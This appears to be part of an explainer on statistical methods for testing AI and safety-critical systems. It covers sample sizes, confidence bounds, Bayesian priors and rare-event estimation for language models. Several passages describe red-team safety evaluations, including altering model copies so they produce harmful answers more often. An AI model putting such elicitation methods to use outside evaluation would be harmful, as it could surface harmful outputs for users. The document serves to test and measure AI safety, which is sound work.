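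The normal approximation is again unreliable when there are few disagreements. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian method for small samples. Arawjo later compared it with a simpler method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before using the normal formula. The simpler method had better worst-case coverage, produced fewer false findings and ran much faster. The Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 inputs. In the example with 12 disagreements, the Bonett–Price interval is 0.2 to 3.8 points.

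### Choosing a method

For independent right-or-wrong verdicts, the Wilson interval is a good default at any sample size. The normal approximation is adequate when the sample contains dozens of errors and dozens of correct outputs, but it saves almost no work. Other methods are better for particular purposes and kinds of data:

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| A safety claim that requires guaranteed coverage | One-sided Clopper–Pearson bound |
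| Earlier evidence that the analyst can defend | Bayesian interval, reported under more than one prior |
| Independent partial marks, with guaranteed coverage | Hoeffding's inequality |
| Independent partial marks in a large sample | Normal approximation, with the standard deviation of the scores |
| Many groups of related trials | Clustered standard error, or a Wilson interval with the effective sample size if errors are rare |
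| Few groups | Bayesian model that includes the groups, reported with the results for each group |
| Several answers to each input | Average for each input, then a standard error across inputs |
| Two models on the same inputs | Paired standard error, or Bonett–Price for small samples or few disagreements |

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee applies only to independent trials, so it does not cover a safety claim about related ones. Testers can restore the guarantee by counting each group of related trials as a single trial. For the billing service, they could draw users at random and count a user as one error if any of that user's disputes involves a severe error. The bound then applies to the share of users who experience a severe error, so the testers would have to write the claim and its threshold in terms of users from the start.

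## How many test inputs a claim needs

Testers calculate an interval after a test. To plan a test, they start with the error rate they want to rule out and calculate how many inputs they need. A claim requires the fewest inputs when the test finds no errors.

### The rule of three

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent tests find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

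(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

At any higher rate, a clean result would be less likely than one in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is −3.00, and for a small p the bottom is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p, or equally p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand analysed in 1983. About 300 error-free tests support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100, and about 3,000 support fewer than 1 in 1,000. For the billing service's threshold of 2.5%, the exact formula gives 119 conversations.

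The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. It becomes 2.3 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99.9% therefore only triples the number of tests, while a tenfold lower rate always takes ten times as many. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact bound of this kind to accept or reject trained controllers whose suppliers keep their internal workings secret. With the paper's example settings of 90% confidence and a failure rate of at most 5%, a controller would pass after 45 simulated runs without a failure.

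### Room for a few errors

If the test finds one error, the upper bound is the rate at which one error or none would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

For small rates the solution is n ≈ 4.7/p, and the same reasoning for two errors gives 6.3/p. The exact numbers of tests, at 95% confidence, are:

| Claim: error rate below | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
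| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,743,863 | 6,295,792 |

The smallest test is often a bad choice because a good model can easily fail it. Suppose the billing service has a true error rate of 1%, well below its 2.5% threshold. It would pass the smallest test, 119 conversations with no errors, only 30% of the time. A test of 250 conversations that allows two errors is equally strict at the threshold, and the service would pass it 54% of the time. With 680 conversations and up to ten errors, it would pass 92% of the time. A company that expects its service's error rate to be well below the threshold should run a larger test.

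Testers also have to set the number of tests and the number of errors allowed in advance. Suppose they plan 119 conversations, extend the test to 188 after one error and to 250 after a second, and accept the service if it meets the limit at any of these points. A service with a true error rate of 2.5% has at most a 5% chance of meeting each limit on its own, but a 9.3% chance of meeting at least one of the three.

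All these numbers assume independent tests. If the tests are related, the numbers must be multiplied by the design effect. For example, if each user contributes ten disputes and errors by the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the number of clean disputes needed rises from 119 to roughly 440.

### Bounding a rate and measuring it

It takes far fewer tests to show that an error rate is below some value than to find out what it is. The margin of a 95% interval is m = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), which rearranges to

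n = 3.84 · p(1 − p) / m².

For a margin of 10% of the rate, m is 0.1p and n is 384(1 − p)/p, or about 384/p when p is small. A tester who wants to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% therefore needs about 384,000 tests. That is about 128 times the 2,995 tests without an error that would bound the rate at 1 in 1,000.

Those 384,000 tests would find about 384 errors. When errors are rare, the number of errors found determines the relative precision, whatever the error rate. A margin of one-fifth of the rate requires about 96 errors. A margin of half the rate requires about 15, though the normal approximation is rough with so few.

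Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tests. Measuring a 3% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,120 tests, and measuring it to within half a point takes about 4,470. If n tests find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/n, which shrinks faster because doubling n halves it. This holds only while the tests keep finding no errors, and 3,000 tests will find none only 5% of the time if the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

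### The sign detector's test set

Pai calculates how many images a test of the No Entry sign detector needs. The requirement is a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, and the safety target allows at most 0.124. Pai takes half of the difference, 0.012, as the largest acceptable gap between the observed and true rates, and allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger one. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

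n = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393 images.

Pai notes that this is a pessimistic figure and that the normal approximation to the binomial would give a smaller one. At a miss rate of 0.124, with the same margin and the same 1 in 1,000 chance, the approximation gives

n = 3.29² × 0.124 × 0.876 / 0.012² ≈ 8,200 images,

a saving of about 69%. At a miss rate of 0.1 it gives about 6,800.

Halving the margin adds even more images than the choice of formula does. If testers only want to show that the miss rate is below 0.124, and they pass the detector when its observed rate is 0.1 or less, they can use the whole difference of 0.024 as the margin in a one-sided test, which needs about 1,800 images. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1 would fail this test about half the time, however many images the testers used, so its developers should aim for a lower rate.

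Even with independent images, none of these tests would confirm the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. By the rule of three, confirming that limit takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, or 180,000 images at 12 per approach.

### What a clean result is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one error rate over another. It is the probability of the result at the first rate divided by its probability at the second. For n clean tests and two candidate rates, p₁ and p₀, the ratio is

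( (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) )ⁿ.

Multiplying the odds between the two rates before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety tests in which evaluators send a model hundreds of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Suppose a developer says that a new model halves the rate of harmful answers, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If 520 requests produce no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, so the test provides almost no evidence for the improvement. Even comparing a rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate of zero gives a ratio of only 0.59.

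The same 520 clean prompts are strong evidence when the candidate error rates are higher. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%.

How small the ratio should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, the regulator should approve the model only if the ratio is 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

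Kaur also argues that above a certain rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. When 520 prompts are used to compare rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the clean result is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. At these rates both results favour the safer model, because the less safe model would produce about five harmful answers and the safer one between two and three. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one harmful answer instead favours the less safe model, by a ratio of 1.54.

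A more revealing test can replace thousands of prompts. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, that result is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 times as likely with an unsafe model as with a safe one. This is about the same ratio as for 4,400 clean prompts when the unsafe model's error rate is 1 in 1,000 and the safe model's is 1 in 2,000. Kaur chose the attackers' success rates for illustration, and a real team would have to measure its success rate against unsafe models on a model known to be unsafe. The whole attack counts as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because the attackers choose each prompt in response to earlier answers.

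If an AI agent fails a dangerous task in every single-attempt test, this may be only weak evidence that it would also fail with repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous task with four steps. Evaluators start an agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The 40 failures support this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

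### Public safety suites

Kaur compares eight public test suites with these limits. Five of them are listed below with their sizes, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers that a clean result would support, and the chance that a model with a given rate would produce a clean result. All the percentages are recalculated from (1 − p)ⁿ and agree with Kaur's wherever the paper gives the same quantity.

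| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound if clean | Chance of a clean result at 1 in 100 | Chance of a clean result at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | below 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 answers would take about 300,000 prompts. For harms that rare, Kaur argues that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger suites.

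Showing that one model is better than another is even harder. Kaur calculates that a test needs 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the same number.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a company that sells security testing and so has a commercial interest in how developers test their models. Readers don't need to trust Kaur to accept the arithmetic, but the assumed rates of harmful answers need scrutiny. Kaur assumes these rates because published estimates are scarce, and acknowledges that the exact percentages depend on them. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that a model should not refuse. SafetyBench, the largest suite in the table, consists of multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure how often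 a model writes something harmful.

### Rates too low for testing alone

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that some systems must be more reliable than any feasible test could demonstrate. Aviation guidance, for example, allows a catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test to demonstrate that rate would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. That would take one copy of the system about 340,000 years, or a thousand copies about 340 years.

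*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes the same argument about self-driving cars. In 2013, road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, its developer would need 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring a rate this low to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

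The developer would also have to keep the car and its software unchanged for all those years. If engineers retrained the model halfway through, the earlier miles would be a test of the old version only.

### Adding evidence from before the test

These calculations use only the test results. Engineers usually know more from simulations, design checks and experience with similar systems. A Bayesian prior can include this knowledge, but nobody can fully justify its exact shape, which strongly affects the estimate when a test finds few or no errors.

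In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the prior that agrees with those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to Kalra and Paddock's figures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose that, before road testing, engineers are 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver, and have no view on how the remaining 10% of probability is distributed.

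After a test without fatalities, the least favourable prior consistent with this belief has two points. It puts the 90% at exactly 100 times as safe as a human driver, a rate of g = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, because among all the cars that fail to meet the claim, one just above the limit is the most likely to have a clean record. The calculation then has three steps:

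1. The odds that the car meets the claim start at 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1.
2. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9 = 2.11.
3. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by about 1 + (p − g), so n miles multiply them by e^(n(p − g)). Setting this equal to 2.11 gives n = ln 2.11 / (p − g), or 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that the test alone would need. The same formula shows how much depends on the initial belief:

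| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times as safe | Miles needed without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

In the last row, the engineers' belief meets the 95% target before the car has driven a mile, so the safety case would depend entirely on their reasons for that belief. A belief of about 50% gives nearly the same answer as the classical calculation, and a weaker one requires more miles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of methods for testing automated driving, therefore concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify fewer miles.

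One fatality would raise the conservative requirement far more than the classical one. The classical requirement would rise from 275 million miles to 435 million, while the conservative requirement, with 90% initial confidence, would rise from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. This is because the least favourable prior changes with the evidence. After a fatality, it is one in which the car, if safe, is almost perfect, so the fatality is strong evidence that the car is not safe. The engineers also have to specify the lowest possible fatality rate. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile; with 10⁻¹², the requirement after one fatality would be about 920 million miles.

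The method can also use evidence from one version of a car to assess the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the 90% belief was about the old version and applies to the new one only through the engineers' comparison of the two.

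Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the least favourable prior depends on the claim, so a prior that is conservative for an upper bound on the error rate can be optimistic for the chance of no failures next year. They also cite work showing that a small correlation between trials can change the results substantially. Using the least favourable prior still means assuming that the engineers' stated beliefs are sound. Engineers can defend ninety per cent confidence more easily for a simple emergency-stop system, which they can check by conventional methods and compare with many predecessors, than for a neural network.

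For moderate error rates, a prior may not be worth the effort of justifying it. If the billing company were 80% confident that its service had an error rate of at most 0.5%, it would need 77 error-free conversations instead of 119 to support its 2.5% threshold. Running the other 42 would probably take less time than justifying the 80% figure.

When direct testing is impossible, developers can build up confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for a new type of aircraft. At certification, evidence from the design and test flights only has to support failure-free operation of the small fleet that will fly in the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet will be larger. The evidence never has to cover the aircraft's whole service life at once, but it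 is weakest when the first passengers fly.

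## Estimating error rates too low to observe directly

A model whose error rate is too low for ordinary tests to detect can still make errors every day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, an error rate of one in a million would mean about 2,500 errors a day.

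For n independent queries and an error rate p, the expected number of errors is np, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million:

| Queries | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% |

The two quantities nearly agree when np is small, but they differ more as np grows. At an error rate of one in a million, a million queries produce one error on average, but they produce none 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time.

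Measuring an error rate of one in a million by direct sampling is slow. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 errors, and therefore about 100 million tests. At one test a second, that would take more than three years. The alternatives need far fewer tests, but each assumes something about where or how errors occur.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw inputs from a distribution in which errors are more common, then weight the results to recover the rate in use. The error rate is Σ P(x) · e(x), where P(x) is the probability of input x in use and e(x) marks an error. If Q(x) is the input's probability in the testers' distribution, multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) gives

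error rate = Σ P(x) · e(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · e(x).

The last sum is the average of [P(x)/Q(x)] · e(x) over inputs drawn from Q. The ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. Testers who draw n inputs from Q can therefore compute

estimated error rate = (1/n) · Σ w(x) · e(x).

This estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives a nonzero probability to every error-causing input that can occur in use. Its precision depends on the choice of Q. The ideal Q would produce only inputs that cause errors, in the same relative proportions as in use. Every draw would then have a weight equal to the error rate, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct that distribution without already knowing the error rate, but testers can try to approximate it.

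Suppose that one billing dispute in 1,000 involves two customers with the same name. The service makes a severe error in one in 1,000 of these disputes and never errs on the others, so its overall error rate is one in a million. The testers suspect that shared names cause trouble, and draw half of their sample from such disputes. The weights are

- shared-name disputes: 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002
- ordinary disputes: 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998.

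In a sample of 200,000 disputes, about 100,000 involve shared names and about 100 of those produce errors. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 200,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Direct sampling would need 500 times as many disputes for the same precision. (With only two groups, this is almost the same as stratified sampling with a very uneven allocation.)

Now suppose that one of the ordinary disputes also produces an error. Its weight is 1.998, so it adds 1.998 / 200,000, or about ten in a million, to the estimate. This is ten times the contribution of the other 100 errors combined, and it raises the estimate from one in a million to eleven in a million.

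The opposite case is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. Suppose the service errs on five in a million ordinary disputes, so that its overall error rate is about six in a million. A sample of 100,000 ordinary disputes will still contain no errors 61% of the time. The testers would then report an error rate of one in a million, with a standard error of 10%, when the true rate is about six times as high. The standard error is this small because it reflects only the errors they found.

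### Splitting

Splitting replaces one very improbable event with a series of fairly probable ones. It requires a score that rises as the model gets closer to an error. For the sign detector, the score could be the amount by which its confidence falls short of the level needed to report a sign. The testers choose a rising series of levels, the last of which is the score at which the model errs. The probability of an error is then

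P(reach level 1) · P(reach level 2, given level 1) · … · P(reach the last level, given the one before).

A common version works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the distribution of interest and score them.
2. Set the first level so that the top tenth of the inputs reach it.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it below the level. A further rule for accepting changes keeps the copies in the proportions of the original distribution above that level.
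5. Repeat from the second step until the level reaches the score for an error, then multiply the fractions.

Six levels with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, where the 1,000 inputs at each level are independent, each fraction has a relative variance of 0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. These variances roughly add, giving 0.054 for the product and a relative standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million inputs to match the precision that splitting achieves with 6,000.

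This comparison overstates the advantage of splitting because it leaves out the small changes in step 4, each of which requires another run of the model. If every copy undergoes 1,000 changes at each of the five later levels, splitting takes 5 million runs, and direct sampling takes less than four times as many. But the advantage grows quickly as errors become rarer. At a rate of one in a billion, splitting needs nine levels and about 8 million runs, while direct sampling needs about 12 billion runs.

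Physicists used splitting in the 1950s to study how particles pass through barriers. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. One test checked 500 safety properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of sampling, had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172, while direct sampling found none for eight of them, even with 10 billion draws per property. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling.

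The results also show that splitting can go wrong if the small changes leave the copies as near-duplicates of a few survivors. Webb and colleagues needed more changes for larger images, and found that some settings biased the estimates for the rarest violations. They also had to stop each run once its estimate fell below a chosen minimum, because a run on a property that cannot fail would otherwise never end. A result of zero therefore means only that the search estimated the rate to be below that minimum.

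Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), replaced the sharp levels with gradual ones. They gave safer inputs progressively less weight instead of discarding every input below a level, and used the slope of the safety score to steer the changes towards failure. Splitting is a special case of their method, which they applied to simulated rockets and self-driving systems, among others. Their bound on the squared relative error is proportional to the number of stages divided by the number of samples. The bound holds for large samples when neighbouring stages overlap enough and the changes mix well, and it assumes that the testers know the distribution of inputs. Sampling cannot find failures in a kind of weather that the simulator never produces.

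### Rare inputs and rare answers

Two services might both have an error rate of one in a million, but the first might always err on one prompt in a million, while the second might have a one-in-a-million chance of erring each time it answers any prompt. Someone who finds one of the prompts the first service gets wrong can cause an error every time by resending it. With the second service, a user can resend any prompt and will get an error after about a million attempts on average.

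Researchers have developed different methods for each case.

### When the rare event is the input

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare inputs in a deliberately simple setting. The task was to estimate how often a random input would lead a model to choose one particular token. The models were small, with one, two or four layers, and always chose the highest-scoring next token, so all the randomness came from the input. Each input was a string of independent random tokens from one of eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of computer code.

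The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to obtain reference probabilities. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, direct sampling would usually never produce a given one of these tokens.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. The simpler one measures how much each possible token at each position tends to raise the target token's score, then draws the helpful tokens more often. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss cases where two tokens matter only in combination. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. Both then weight the results to correct for drawing some inputs more often than the original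 distribution would.

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it never finds an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate the probability without finding one. Their main method of this kind uses the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the output.
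2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, and count how many of the n² combinations would produce the target token.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. They can have no overall correlation and still tend to take extreme values together, and rare outputs depend on those extremes.

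In the original comparison, importance sampling did better than the activation-based methods, and both did better than direct sampling. Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) showed in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this ranking depended heavily on the scoring method. The original score becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester with a real model would not know those probabilities, because the test is meant to estimate them.

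Parulekar and Liu used a score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The researchers also introduced a version of splitting that works on activations. Its estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token.

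The new method usually did best when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The method that overestimates did better when the score penalised underestimates much more, as the original score does. The original score's penalty is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. This gives 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 for one ten times too high. An evaluator therefore has to decide which mistake is worse before judging which method is best.

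These results don't yet show that the methods work on a modern language model. The largest model tested had four layers, and the random strings it was tested on looked nothing like real prompts. Splitting on activations can also reach combinations of activations that no actual text would produce. The reference probabilities are also imprecise at the low end. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its reference value a standard error of 48%.

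### When the rare event is the answer

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied rare harmful answers to a fixed prompt. They gave five models the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT suite. For each request, they first took one answer in which the model always chose its most probable token, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4.

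Some of this increase could come from the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. The researchers acknowledge that their judge, itself a language model, makes mistakes. For rates this low, auditors need to check the flagged answers themselves.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers for every request. They altered a copy of each model to give harmful answers more often, and drew answers from this copy, called the proposal model. They weighted each answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would. A model's probability of writing an answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so anyone with full access to both models can calculate the weight.

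The alteration has to be strong enough that the copy produces harmful answers, but not so strong that it produces answers the original almost never would. If the two models differ too much, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose an alteration, then applied it to all the requests.

They report that the method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also needed fewer answers to estimate how often two models flatter users or invent facts, with the largest gains for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

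The comparison provides little evidence about the lowest rates because it leaves out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, where importance sampling should help most. The direct estimates are also imprecise. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at about five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible number of direct samples.

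A precise estimate for one prompt may not apply even to a paraphrase. For each of 309 of the requests, the researchers had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings that weren't meant to trick the model being tested. For the request with the five-in-a-trillion estimate, the most dangerous rewording had an estimated probability of 0.15%. A developer who wants the error rate across users therefore has to sample prompts as well as answers.

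### Splitting answers before they are complete

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues adapted weighted ensemble sampling to language models. This method is a form of splitting that chemists and physicists use in simulations. Every token comes from the original model, so testers don't need an altered copy. They save effort by choosing which unfinished answers to continue more than once.

Suppose the testers start 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After a few tokens, 990 look ordinary and ten look suspicious, meaning they might become harmful. The testers then continue 500 answers from each group. They choose these at random within the group, copying the ten suspicious beginnings many times. To keep each group's total weight unchanged, they give each ordinary answer a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198 and each suspicious one a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. They can repeat this process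 several times before the model finishes the answers.

If five of the suspicious answers turn out harmful, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. The estimate is unbiased however the testers form the groups, because copying and discarding within a group preserves its weight on average. Good groups only make it more precise. A single harmful answer in the ordinary group would add 0.00198, about 20 times the estimate above, so poor grouping can let one answer dominate the result, as a poor choice of Q can in importance sampling.

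Liu and colleagues used TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, to test several ways of forming the groups. In roughly a million direct samples for one prompt, about 1.24 in 100,000 continuations were toxic. The researchers ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run.

| How the testers group unfinished answers | Efficiency compared with direct sampling | Runs that gave an estimate of zero |
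|---|---|---|
| By the model's activations, then by toxicity score | 2.16 times | 2.9% |
| By toxicity score throughout | 0.38 times | 5.9% |
| At random | 0.18 times | 91.2% |

The toxicity score works badly on its own because a story's first few words rarely show whether it will become toxic. Activations can contain earlier signs. With the best grouping, the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, but the standard deviation across runs was still larger than the estimate itself. The average over the 40 runs was within 5% of the reference value, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of 28%.

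On this prompt, estimates from the method of Angell and colleagues varied more than estimates from direct sampling would have. This result comes from a single prompt and a rival team's implementation, but it suggests that the saving of 10 to 20 times may not carry over to other models and tasks. Tests on larger models give only limited evidence about rare errors. The reported rates for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, so direct sampling would have found about 3 to 39 harmful answers in 1,024 samples.

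Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of an error changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. With the old samples, the best versions of their method estimated about 28.5. The altered-copy method estimated 12.1, because the copy had learned to produce only what counted as toxic under the old definition. A company that expects to revise its severity scale would do better to keep samples from the original model.

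### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Importance sampling and splitting are meant to produce rare errors during the test. Another approach is to measure less extreme cases and extrapolate from them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a few hundred or a thousand queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query among tens of thousands would be.

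Their method depends on the fact that a query can be risky even if the first answer to it is harmless. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, one test will almost certainly miss this, but the probability still shows that the query is more dangerous than one with a probability of one in a billion. The forecast has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's answer contains the unwanted behaviour.
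2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores, and for each one calculate the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For n future queries, set the share to 1/n, read the score from the line, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on this kind of plot.

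A line on this scale has a simple meaning. Write each probability as a power of ten, so that one in a million is 10⁻⁶. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast continues at that pace:

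| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Small changes in the observed values can have large effects on the forecast. If the probability for the riskiest query in 1,000 were 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, or about a third as high, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be almost six times lower. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it less sensitive to any one of them, but the ten riskiest queries in a small test still vary a good deal by chance.

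The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half. The other is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once. If their probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, this chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

It can be high even if no single query is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

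Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. They fitted lines to 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low worry developers most because they make a model look safer than it is.

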